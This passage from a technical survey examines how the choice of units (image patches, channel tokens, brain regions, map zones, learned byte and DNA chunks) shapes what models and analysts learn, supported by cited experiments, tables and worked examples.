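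Which patches are hidden matters as well as how many. Of the six ways to hide two patches, only two lead the learner to recover the breed, because the other four leave part of the head and part of the body visible. If the mask always hid the whole head or the whole body, the learner would recover the breed every time. This suggests that larger masking units should help a model learn high-level variables even when the share of hidden pixels stays the same.

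Real images fit the assumptions only loosely. For the assumptions to hold in this example, a patch of tail would have to reveal the breed with certainty. The theorem also treats each mask separately, whereas a single network learns from many random masks.

### The ImageNet experiments

Kong and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained Base-size masked autoencoders, froze them and fitted a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to their vectors. They also measured shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The last column gives the share of these pictures that the model classified by shape.

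| Share of image hidden | Linear-probe accuracy | Classified by shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.45% | 14% |
| 25% | 53.58% | 25% |
| 50% | 60.07% | 25% |
| 75% | 67.41% | 26% |
| 90% | 62.97% | 20% |

The theory predicts the fall at 90%, but a simpler explanation is that the model had too few visible patches to learn from. It saw about 20 per image, compared with 49 at a masking ratio of 75%, and this could have hurt its performance regardless of which latents generate photographs. The shape results support the theory at the extremes but hardly change between 25% and 75%, even though probe accuracy rises by 14 points over that range.

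The researchers then kept the masking ratio at 75% and varied the side of the masking unit, the smallest block that the mask can hide. In their main table, where the network's own patches stayed at side 8 and only the mask changed, accuracy rises to its highest value at side 32. Yet they write that accuracy drops significantly there. That sentence probably describes results in an appendix for networks whose patches grew along with the masking unit, where accuracy does fall at 32.

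| Side of masking unit | Network's patch fixed at 8 | Network's patch equal to the masking unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.57% | 62.57% |
| 16 | 68.96% | 67.41% |
| 32 | 73.31% | 55.51% |

Hiding larger blocks helped, as the dog example suggests. Accuracy on sketches, which have little texture, rose from 10.73% to 28.30% as the masking unit grew. But with a masking unit of 32, enlarging the network's own patch from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. The decline that the theory predicts for very large masking units did not appear, perhaps because a side of 32 is not large enough.

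These models may also learn something less abstract than a breed. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, found that a masked autoencoder groups an image's patches by texture and colour from very early in training, and they identify this grouping with Kong's $c$. Kong and colleagues had described texture as low-level detail that a good mask leaves out, but the theory does not require this. If a dog has the same fur all over, the hidden and visible parts share its texture, whether people would call it high-level or low-level. Shin and colleagues then used the early groups to choose masks that cover the whole main object, which sped up learning.

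### Scrambling the pixels

Changing the patch size usually also changes the number of tokens, and therefore the amount of computation. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by keeping 196 tokens of 256 pixels each and changing only which pixels were grouped together. They did this by swapping pairs of pixels before cutting up each image, using the same swaps for every image.

Swapping 10,000 pairs of pixels, about 40% of the image, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 80.5%. Swapping 25,000 pairs, nearly the whole image, reduced it to 57.6%. Removing the position vectors, which encode where each patch came from, reduced accuracy only to 81.2%. Keeping neighbouring pixels in the same token matters much more than giving the model the tokens' positions.

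Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the shared weights explain much of the damage. With ordinary patches, weights that detect a vertical edge work equally well anywhere in the image. After the scrambling, each token contains pixels from a different set of scattered places, and no single set of weights suits every token, so this learner can use less of the information even though all of it is still there.

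### Single pixels as tokens

A model can also work without patches. Nguyen and colleagues gave each pixel its own token and let the model learn the position vectors with no information about which pixels are neighbours. They compared these models with others of the same size that used 2 × 2 patches.

| Task | Model size | 2 × 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 images, 100 categories) | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
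| CIFAR-100 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at low resolution | Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

A model can therefore learn well even when neighbouring pixels are in separate tokens. Scrambled tokens are harmful because they force unrelated pixels together, while single-pixel tokens let the model combine whichever pixels are useful. Single-pixel tokenization requires four times as many tokens as 2 × 2 patches.

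Researchers could easily miss the benefit of single-pixel tokens, because it depends on what they hold fixed. With the number of tokens fixed at 196, smaller patches mean a coarser image. A model with single-pixel tokens can read only a 14 × 14 image, and it was the worst model in the comparison. With the image fixed at 64 × 64, every reduction in patch size raised accuracy and single pixels were best, though smaller patches also gave the model more computation.

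### More detail, more tokens or smaller units

In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the patch side from 16 pixels to 1 on full 224 × 224 images, which gives 50,176 tokens per image at the smallest size. Attention would have taken too much computation, so they used Adventurer, a model that replaces it with a mechanism whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. ImageNet accuracy was 82.6% with side 16, 83.9% with side 8, 84.3% with side 4, 84.5% with side 2 and 84.6% with side 1. The last halving added 0.1 points and took about four times as much computation as side 2.

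They also trained DeiT-Base, a vision transformer that does use attention, with up to 4,096 tokens. Arranging their results by token count helps separate some of the possible causes.

| Image | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| 128 × 128 | – | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% |

Within a column, a token covers the same part of the picture in both rows but contains four times as many pixels in the lower row. The extra detail adds between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Along a row, the same pixels are cut into smaller patches, which adds as much as 8.7 points in a single step when there are few tokens.

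Shrinking the patches from 8 × 8 to 2 × 2 pixels raised DeiT-Base's accuracy on 128 × 128 images from 81.0% to 82.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from smaller patches to information that large patches lose irreversibly, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the 192 numbers in an 8 × 8 patch fit easily into the 768 entries DeiT-Base uses to represent it. The larger patches probably kept the information in a form that was harder for the model to use.

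Smaller patches also give the model more tokens to compute with. To test whether this alone explained the gains, Wang and colleagues kept 16 × 16 patches and lengthened the sequence by interpolating extra vectors between the real ones. Going from 64 to 1,024 tokens this way raised DeiT-Base's accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 4.2 points for smaller patches. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) takes this as evidence that patch size changes the local building blocks available to a model, not just their number.

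Overlapping patches complicate this conclusion. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) kept the patch size fixed but took patches at closer intervals, and accuracy was nearly as good as with smaller patches. Unlike an interpolated vector, which only blends vectors the model already has, an overlapping patch is a new combination of pixels. The most likely explanation is that a model benefits from many distinct views of small areas, each with its own share of the computation, and that the size of each view matters less. But overlap also records each pixel several times, so it may recover detail that a single patch vector drops.

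### One network, several patch sizes

An ordinary vision transformer works well only at the patch size it was trained on. Beyer and colleagues trained FlexiViT to handle many sizes by picking a random patch width from 8 to 48 pixels at each training step and resizing the weights to fit. The resulting single set of weights performed about as well as separate models each trained at one size.

This allows a closer look at how patch size affects a model's internal representations, because the learned weights are the same at every size. The vectors for image areas were similar across patch sizes in the early layers, diverged about halfway through the network and converged again in the last block. The final convergence is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the model to imitate one teacher's answers at every patch size. The divergence is more informative because the training did not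 require it.

The experiments also give good evidence that patch size affects which features a model uses, as well as its accuracy. In a picture of a fork, the model used different areas when the patches were 48 pixels wide than when they were 8 pixels wide. Its preference for texture over shape also varied with patch size, and at each size was close to the preference of an ordinary model trained at that size. The experiments do not show whether these effects come from the size of the patches or the number of tokens, because both changed together.

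Attention maps are weaker evidence. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026), medical-image models with 2×2-pixel patches focused on the relevant areas in selected examples, while models with 28×28-pixel patches spread their attention evenly. But a map from the larger patches has only 1/196 as many cells, so it cannot show the same detail.

Beyer and colleagues got better results across 35 object-detection datasets by choosing a patch size for each dataset than by always using the smallest patches.

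### Forest height from single pixels

Satellite images are a demanding test for patches because a single pixel can cover 10 × 10 metres of ground. In *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing*, Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate forest height from such images. They combined patch sides of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels with vectors of 12 to 384 entries and trained nearly every combination five times.

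Smaller patches gave smaller errors at a given vector width, but the advantage shrank as the vectors got wider. In a check against accurate height measurements from aircraft, the best width was 96 for single pixels and 192 for every larger patch. Both results suggest that larger patches do worse partly because each vector has to represent more pixels. Each halving of the patch side roughly quadrupled training time.

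Dividing the images into patches also left a faint grid in the height maps from every model with patches larger than one pixel. The grid's cells were the size of the model's patches.

The training labels came from a laser on the International Space Station and were noisy, which favours models that make smooth predictions. Errors were 25% to 37% lower when measured against the aircraft data, and they fell most for the models that were already better, such as those with small patches. A test with only the noisy labels would have understated how much patch size matters.

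A single-pixel model did worse than patch-based models in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026), which used artificial images and a yes-or-no question. The single-pixel model fell to chance when images reached 34 pixels a side, and the patch-based models did so somewhere between 50 and 61. However, the patch-based models had already trained on ImageNet and also differed in size and sequence length, so the result is only weak evidence about patches themselves.

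### Units that follow outlines

A square patch can contain half an ear and some of the sky behind it. A model can instead divide the image into segments, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization* (Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges regions with their most similar neighbours. It then selects a set of regions that describes the image well without using too many, and resizes each region to fit the model's usual input.

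In models trained from scratch on ImageNet, using segments instead of patches raised the Base model's accuracy from 81.9% to 83.2% but barely changed the Small model's (79.9% and 80.0%). When the researchers instead classified each image by its nearest neighbours among the Base model's vectors, segments had no advantage (80.3%, against 80.4% for patches). The number of segments also varies from image to image, so this comparison does not hold computation fixed.

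Segments seem to help more when the task is about separate objects. *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* (2024) reports that a vision-language model learned much faster with segments than with patches, and was much better at counting objects and naming their size, material and shape. The images were computer-generated scenes of simple solids, whose clean outlines are nearly ideal for segments. *A Spitting Image* (2024) found that maps of what a segment-based model relied on closely followed the contents of photographs. This is partly because such maps can only be made of segments.

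Units need not correspond to areas of the image. Some image compressors use register tokens, extra vectors that collect information from the whole image. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (2026) compared them with tokens that each come from one patch and found similar image quality when the training was comparable. The register tokens also developed a two-dimensional grid structure, although nothing tied them to particular places. But the image had already been cut into 256 patches before the register tokens collected information from it, so the grid may come partly from the patches.

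## Grouping sensors, brain regions and map areas

The pixels of a photograph form a grid, so the builder of a vision model can start with square patches. Many other kinds of data have no obvious unit for grouping. A power company takes readings from hundreds of customers every hour, a brain scanner records thousands of points every second or so, and a census office can draw its districts in many ways. Brain researchers and geographers also usually average the readings in each group, so their groupings remove detail as well as rearranging the data.

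### One token per moment or one per channel

An analyst can group a weather log by day or by station, and a transformer that forecasts from many instruments requires a similar choice. If there are $N$ instruments, or channels, with $T$ readings each, the same readings can be divided into $T$ tokens that each contain all the readings from one moment, or into $N$ tokens that each contain the whole history of one channel.

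Most earlier transformer forecasters used one token per moment, but *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one token per channel. It keeps the standard parts of the transformer, but attention now compares channels instead of moments, and the feedforward step processes one channel's history instead of a snapshot of all the channels.

Liu and colleagues made the switch because a snapshot can combine quantities as different as temperature and air pressure, and because the same event often reaches different channels at different times. If a front reaches the hill at 14:00 and the valley at 16:00, no single snapshot contains both arrivals.

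In their main tests, the models usually took the last 96 time steps as input and predicted the next 96 to 720. Switching to channel tokens reduced the squared error of a plain transformer by an average of 38.9%, and that of four variants by 17% to 36%. But these figures reflect other changes as well as the regrouping. The table shows the squared errors from a separate test, in which the researchers varied which component handled the channels and which handled time.

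| Dataset | Channels | Original transformer | Attention over moments, in the separate test | Channel tokens without attention | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 321 | 0.277 | 0.202 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| Road traffic | 862 | 0.665 | 0.863 | 0.461 | 0.428 |
| Weather | 21 | 0.657 | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.258 |

On the weather data, attention over moments did as well as iTransformer in the separate test, so something other than the grouping probably explains most of the improvement over the original transformer. On the traffic data, attention over moments had twice the error of iTransformer, so the grouping seems to matter there.

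Without attention, iTransformer forecasts each channel from its own history alone, and its error was only 3% to 8% higher than the full model's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping each channel's history together rather than from comparing channels.

Channel tokens also helped less when there were few channels. On electricity use, which has more channels, iTransformer had an error of 0.178 and its closest rival 0.192. On datasets with seven or eight channels, simple linear models had slightly lower errors than iTransformer (0.380 against 0.383 for readings from electrical transformers, and 0.354 against 0.360 for exchange rates).

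*Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* (2025) applied the same regrouping to a transformer, to Mamba (a sequence model that does not use attention) and to a simple feedforward network. All three did better than their original versions on three benchmarks, which is further evidence that the benefit does not depend on attention. Attention over channels requires a lot of computation in large sensor networks, because 862 road sensors require about 743,000 comparisons, while 96 moments require about 9,200. *Towards Efficient Large Scale Spatial-Temporal Time Series Forecasting via Improved Inverted Transformers* (2025) proposes a more efficient inverted transformer for such networks.

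### Averaging brain signals into regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often use an atlas to group the voxels into regions, average the signals in each region, and draw a link between two regions if their averages rise and fall together. This assumes that the voxels in a region behave alike.

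Korhonen, Saarimäki and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of Regions of Interest as nodes of fMRI functional brain networks*, propose a measure of how well a region meets this assumption. They define its consistency, $c$, as the average correlation between its voxels. If the region has $n$ voxels with equally strong signals, the average correlation between a voxel and the regional average is

$$r = \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

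For a region of 100 voxels, this is 0.90 if the consistency is 0.8 and 0.46 if it is 0.2. *Potential Use and Challenges of Functional Connectivity Mapping in Intractable Epilepsy* warns that the average of a region with several distinct signals may not represent any of them. In the extreme case, half the voxels do the opposite of the other half, so the average is flat.

Averaging can also make a weak link look strong. Suppose two regions have 100 voxels each and a consistency of 0.2, and a voxel in one region typically has a correlation of 0.15 with a voxel in the other. The correlation between the two averages is then 0.15 / 0.208 = 0.72, because averaging cancels most of the noise in individual voxels and keeps what the voxels share. A researcher could reasonably report either a strong link between the regions or a weak link between their voxels, and Korhonen and colleagues note that the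 two approaches produce different networks.

Misplaced boundaries are a more serious problem. Suppose brain area P affects Q and Q affects R, with no direct link between P and R. If each linked pair has a correlation of 0.7, P and R have a correlation of 0.49. Researchers can remove this indirect correlation by using a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two signals are related when a third is held fixed. With Q held fixed, the partial correlation between P and R is zero, which is correct because they have no direct link.

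Now suppose the atlas is slightly wrong, so that the signal for P is 80% P and 20% R, and the signal for R is 80% R and 20% P. The partial correlation between P and R rises to 0.47, while those for the two real links fall from 0.57 to 0.42. The estimated network now shows its strongest link between P and R, which have no real link.

In *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011), Smith and colleagues simulated recordings from networks whose links they knew. They found that badly drawn regions were extremely damaging to the estimated networks, and they urged caution about using regions from structural atlases, which follow the brain's anatomy instead of its activity.

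Anatomical atlases combine areas that behave differently. For example, *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence* notes that many atlases treat the anterior cingulate cortex as one region, although its connections vary from one part to another. One alternative is to draw the boundaries from the signals. *Altered Resting State Brain Networks in Parkinson's Disease* describes how researchers split the regions of a widely used anatomical atlas into 343 smaller ones by grouping voxels with correlated signals. The new regions reproduced the default-mode network, a set of areas that are active together at rest, much better than the original ones did. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used correlations both to draw the regions and to find the network.

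Vision research offers a more independent check. Researchers can find the boundaries between visual areas by showing people images in different parts of their field of view. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* describes a study that drew boundaries from many scans of one person at rest. The boundary of the primary visual area, V1, matched the one found with images. But when the researchers averaged boundaries across people, the averaged map had false boundaries in the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 and missed some real ones. A single atlas for everyone can therefore be wrong about individuals even if it is based on brain activity.

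### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied the effects of grouping for longer than brain researchers have. Results can depend on the choice of map areas, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Its scale effect comes from changing the number and size of the areas, and its zoning effect comes from moving their boundaries while keeping their number the same.

In this invented example, nine farms lie on a three-by-three grid. Each cell gives a farm's wheat yield followed by its barley yield, in tonnes per hectare.

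| | West | Centre | East | Average of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| South | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **Average of column** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | |

Across the nine farms, the correlation between wheat and barley is zero. The correlation between their averages is +1 if an analyst groups the farms by row, and −1 if the analyst groups them by column.

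Both groupings reveal a real influence on the crops. Suppose the south gets more sun, which helps both crops, and the soil changes from west to east in a way that helps wheat and harms barley. Averaging over each row evens out the soil differences and shows the effect of the sun, while averaging over each column evens out the sun and shows the effect of the soil. As with the sensors and lamps, two analysts who grouped the same data differently would posit different hidden variables.

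*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* explains how this happens by splitting the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, into two parts. If zone $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $N$ records, then

$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\text{Cov}_i(x,y),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ are the zone's averages and $\text{Cov}_i$ is the covariance within the zone. Averaging keeps the first term and deletes the second. When the farms are grouped by row, the terms are +2/3 and −2/3, and when they are grouped by column, the signs are reversed. An analyst who still has the records for each farm can calculate both terms under any grouping. An analyst with only the averages cannot.

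### A thousand maps of Iowa

In 1979, the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor compared the share of votes for the Republican presidential candidate in 1968 with the share of people over 65 in Iowa's 99 counties. The correlation across counties was 0.35. They then merged the counties into larger zones in many different ways. According to *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), they found that the correlation could vary widely even when the number of zones stayed the same.

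The table gives results from a later rerun with 1,000 random maps for each number of zones. Every zone consists of adjoining counties. The rerun used people over 60 instead of over 65, and its correlation across counties was 0.22.

| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
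| 60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 98 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With six zones, a mapmaker could therefore present old age and Republican voting as opposed, unrelated or almost perfectly linked, even when each zone had to consist of adjoining counties. Letting zones combine counties from anywhere in the state widened the range of correlations only somewhat, to between −0.59 and 0.99. This weakens the argument that a preference for local parts is enough to determine how to divide the data.

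According to Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, the average correlation also tends to rise as the zones get larger, because smoothing hides variation over small areas. The best-known case is the sociologist William Robinson's 1950 study of race and illiteracy in the United States. The correlation was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions. Treating the last figure as a fact about individuals would be a serious error, known as the ecological fallacy.

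The effect of the boundaries depends on how similar neighbouring places are. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* used artificial maps of 400 regions. Merging the regions into 40 zones removed about 58% of the covariance between two variables when neighbouring regions had similar values, and about 96% when neighbours tended to differ. The correlations also varied less between maps when neighbours were similar.

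### What researchers do about the boundaries

In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) measured the correlation between population density and the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote, using several kinds of area within each US state. With congressional districts, the correlation ranged from almost −1 in Idaho to almost +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is uninformative because the state has only two districts, and any two points lie on a straight line. With counties, which are more numerous and whose boundaries politicians do not currently redraw, the correlation also varied greatly between states.

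In one of their simulations, a variable had a significant negative relationship with the outcome at individual locations but a significant positive one on most of the maps with larger areas. They also reanalysed a study that had linked support for Brexit to competition from imports. The link was no longer significant in some of the models when they used larger regions, which are common in other research on the same question.

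Researchers often respond by repeating an analysis with a second set of areas to check that the result holds. Lee and colleagues argue that this provides little reassurance, because a result can hold under one change of map and fail under the next. They recommend that researchers first explain why a particular kind of area suits their question. For example, congressional districts suit a study of how members of Congress respond to voters. Mennis adds that a result need not hold at every scale to be valid, since a change between scales may indicate the scale at which a process operates. In the farm example, the disagreement between rows and columns suggests that there are two different causes.

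Most researchers do not address the problem. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* cites a review which found that only about 1% of publications using spatially aggregated data acknowledged it. According to Johnston and Jones in *A classic that wasn’t*, Openshaw and Taylor had suggested that geographers might neglect the problem because they thought it insoluble or trivial, or feared that admitting it would cast doubt on much of their work.

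### Skipping and averaging moments

Grouping over time can hide causes in two ways. One is subsampling, which means recording a process less often than it changes. Suppose station X sends out random pulses, each of which reaches station Y an hour later and station Z an hour after that. An analyst who reads the stations only at even hours sees a pulse at X at 12:00 and at Z at 14:00, but misses it at Y at 13:00. The pulses the analyst sees at Y left X at an odd hour and reach Z at an odd hour, so the analyst misses them at both. In these data, X predicts Z, and Y is unrelated to either. The causal graph would therefore have an arrow from X to Z, although X affects Z only through Y, and would lack the real arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z.

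The other is averaging, which can hide the delay between cause and effect, as in Tiao and Wei's result. If Y repeats X's hourly readings one hour later and the readings are independent, the correlation between X and the next hour's Y is 1. With daily averages, almost all the dependence falls within a single day. X's correlation with Y is 23/24, or 0.96, on the same day and only 0.04 with the next day's Y.

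Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, address subsampling by searching for the causal structures at the faster rate that could have produced the structure found at the slow rate of measurement. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, treat the missing moments as latent variables and use a later reading of the same quantity as a substitute for each one. They show that this can recover the whole causal structure without assuming a particular mathematical form for the effects. But the substitute has to contain some trace of the missing value. The pulses in the example leave no trace at Y, so Y's reading at 14:00 gives no information about 13:00.

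### Recovering the layout of sensors from their readings

If nobody knows where a set of sensors is, an analyst may still be able to work out which ones are neighbours, because nearby sensors often have similar readings. One way is to define the distance between two sensors as the information that each has and the other lacks:

$$d(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - 2I(X;Y).$$

This distance is zero if each sensor determines the other. For the three sensors that register two lamps, the distance is 1 bit from A to B, 1 bit from B to C and 2 bits from A to C. Three points with these distances lie on a straight line in the order A, B, C, so the readings alone are enough to put the sensors in a row.

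With more sensors, the analyst calculates the distance between every pair and then looks for positions in a plane that fit those distances, but the long distances can distort the layout. Suppose each rain gauge in a row reports rain half the time, each agrees with the next on 90% of days, and gauges farther apart are related only through those between them. The distance is 0.94 bits between neighbours, 1.36 bits between gauges two places apart and 1.60 bits between gauges three places apart. On a straight line, the last two would be 1.88 and 2.81. The measured distances are too short because they can never exceed 2 bits, the value for two unrelated gauges, so fitting all of them would bend the row into a curve. A common solution is to use only the distances between close neighbours and add them up along the row.

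Pierce and Kuipers used a related method in 1997 for a simulated robot that started with no information about what its sensors were. The robot worked out how the sensors were arranged from the differences between their readings. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007), Le Roux and colleagues applied the idea to images whose pixels they had shuffled. About a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels.

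Mutual information is hard to estimate from so few images. Two pixels with 256 brightness levels each have 65,536 possible combinations, most of which would never occur in a thousand images. Correlation can be estimated from much less data. *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations* (2023) used it to restore shuffled images, both artificial ones and photographs of landscapes, faces and animals. The researchers placed each pixel in a plane according to its correlations with the others. The restored images were very close to the originals, including images they had not used to find the positions. The restored images still needed rotating and rescaling, because correlations do not show which way is up or how large the picture is.

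The method works only if every image is shuffled in the same way. The scrambled images that Nguyen and colleagues gave to a vision transformer meet this condition, so a learner could probably have restored them before cutting them into patches. The method would also fail if the pixels were pure noise and had nothing in common with their neighbours. Mixing the sensors can also make it fail. For example, "rain on the hill" and "the stations disagree" share no information, so the distance between them is as large as between unrelated sensors.

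The method also assumes that similarity fades with distance in much the same way everywhere. Matching areas in the left and right halves of the brain are far apart but often have similar signals, so a map based on those signals would tend to place them together. Such a map shows which sensors share information, and this may be more useful for prediction than their physical positions.

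## Models that learn where to place the boundaries

The layout of sensors shows which ones are neighbours, but not where one group should end and the next begin. The symbols in text and DNA already come in order, so only the boundaries between groups have to be chosen. A tokenizer sets these boundaries before training starts, while some newer models read single bytes or DNA letters and learn where to place them. If all such models found the same units, nobody would have to choose a division in advance.

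These models group bytes mainly to save computation. Small networks process every byte, while a much larger network runs only once per unit.

### Cutting where the next byte is uncertain

In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) start a new unit wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A separate language model with about 100 million parameters assigns a probability to each possible value of the next byte. They measure the uncertainty at byte $t$ by the entropy of those probabilities, $H_t$.

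The global rule starts a unit at byte $t$ if $H_t$ exceeds a threshold. The relative rule starts one if the rise from the previous byte, $H_t - H_{t-1}$, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the text is "windy day", from a weather diary. Before the first letter, the small model gives f, r, s and w a probability of 1/4 each, which is 2 bits of entropy. After "w" it gives 1/2 to i and 1/4 each to a and e, which is 1.5 bits. After "wind" it gives 1/2 each to y and a space, which is 1 bit. The next word is equally likely to be "day", "evening", "morning" or "night", so its first letter has 2 bits. The remaining bytes are certain, so they have 0 bits each.

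| Byte | w | i | n | d | y | space | d | a | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The units depend on the rule and the threshold (an underscore marks the space).

| Rule | Threshold | Units | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1.75 bits | windy_, day | 4.5 bytes |
| Global | 1.25 bits | w, indy_, day | 3 bytes |
| Global | 0.75 bits | w, ind, y_, day | 2.25 bytes |
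| Relative | 0.75 bits | wind, y_, day | 3 bytes |

The relative rule and the global rule at 1.25 bits both give units that average 3 bytes, but the only unit they share is "day". Real units can look just as odd. An example from Pagnoni and colleagues splits "George R.R. Martin" into "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin", because the rest of the name is easy to predict after the first two letters.

The same words can also be divided into different units in different places. If the diary has already repeated "windy day" several times, the small model will predict the whole phrase and the boundaries will disappear. Pagnoni and colleagues saw units grow this way in repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions. For their largest model, they used the relative rule and cleared the small model's memory at every new line.

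### Cutting where neighbouring vectors differ

In the Byte Latent Transformer, training never adjusts the boundaries to suit the large network. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, changed this with a model called H-Net, which learns its boundaries along with everything else. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it. H-Net then calculates a boundary score from the angle between neighbouring vectors:

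$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big),$$

where $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the vectors at byte $t$ and the byte before it. A unit starts where $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which means an angle of 90° or more. An angle of 60° gives a score of 0.25 and no boundary, while 120° gives 0.75 and a boundary.

Training changes a network in small steps, but a boundary is either there or not. H-Net gets around this by blending each unit's output with the output of the unit before it:

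$$\bar z_j = P_j z_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1},$$

where $P_j$ is the score at the start of unit $j$. With a score of 0.75, a quarter of the result comes from earlier units. If more blending would improve the predictions, training lowers the score, and the boundary disappears once the score falls below 0.5.

Good predictions alone do not keep the units at a useful length. The network may keep nearly every byte as its own unit, which saves no computation, or merge so many that it loses information. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average length towards a target of $N$ bytes:

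$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big),$$

where $F$ is the share of bytes that start a unit and $G$ is the average boundary score. With $N = 6$, the penalty is 1 if both equal one sixth and 1.8 if both equal one half. H-Net can also repeat the whole procedure on its own units to form a second level of larger ones.

### Words, phrases and pieces of DNA

In Hwang and colleagues' English examples, an H-Net with one level places most boundaries at spaces. In an H-Net with two levels, the first level marks spaces and the opening letters of words, and the second forms words and short phrases such as "the backbone" and "such as". The model often separates words even when the researchers remove the spaces.

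*H-Net++* (2025) tests an adapted version on Persian against boundaries marked by linguists. More than 90% of the boundaries it placed at verb prefixes were correct, compared with 78% for ezafe, a link between a noun and its modifier that informal writing often omits. Learned units can therefore match morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, but they match best when the morphemes are common and regular.

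DNA has no spaces, and *DNACHUNKER* (2026) finds that both fixed-length tokens and byte-pair encoding cut through known motifs, short sequences with a biological function. *LDARNet* (Ledneva and Kuznetsov, 2026) trains an H-Net-style model to fill in hidden DNA letters. The model's boundaries line up with motifs in promoters, the regions where cells start to read a gene, and with splice junctions, where cells cut and rejoin the gene's RNA copy. With equal computation, learned boundaries do up to 14 percentage points better than evenly spaced ones at predicting chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around.

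*dnaHNet* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first level of its model, trained on DNA from bacteria and similar organisms, captures the repeating pattern of codons, the groups of three letters that each specify one amino acid. The researchers had set that level's target length to three letters to match codons, so the model may have discovered where codons start, but not how long they are. They also set the second level to join two units at a time, because neighbouring codons tend to occur in particular pairs.

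### Comparisons at equal computation

Pagnoni and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same amount of computation. Their entropy-based model averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer. After training, however, they lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved the scores but cut the text into more units. Some of the small lead may therefore come from extra computation during the tests.

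Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of placing boundaries at two computing budgets. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Units | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokenizer | 0.756, 53.3% | 0.730, 55.5% |
| Every six bytes | 0.780, 51.6% | – |
| Cut at spaces and similar bytes | 0.755, 53.4% | 0.726, 57.1% |
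| Learned, one level | 0.755, 53.6% | 0.728, 56.2% |
| Learned, two levels | 0.743, 55.5% | 0.715, 58.2% |

Among one-level models, learned boundaries were no better overall than a handwritten rule that cuts at spaces. The two-level model did best, but the comparison didn't include a two-level model with handwritten boundaries, so the gain may come from the extra level rather than from learning the boundaries.

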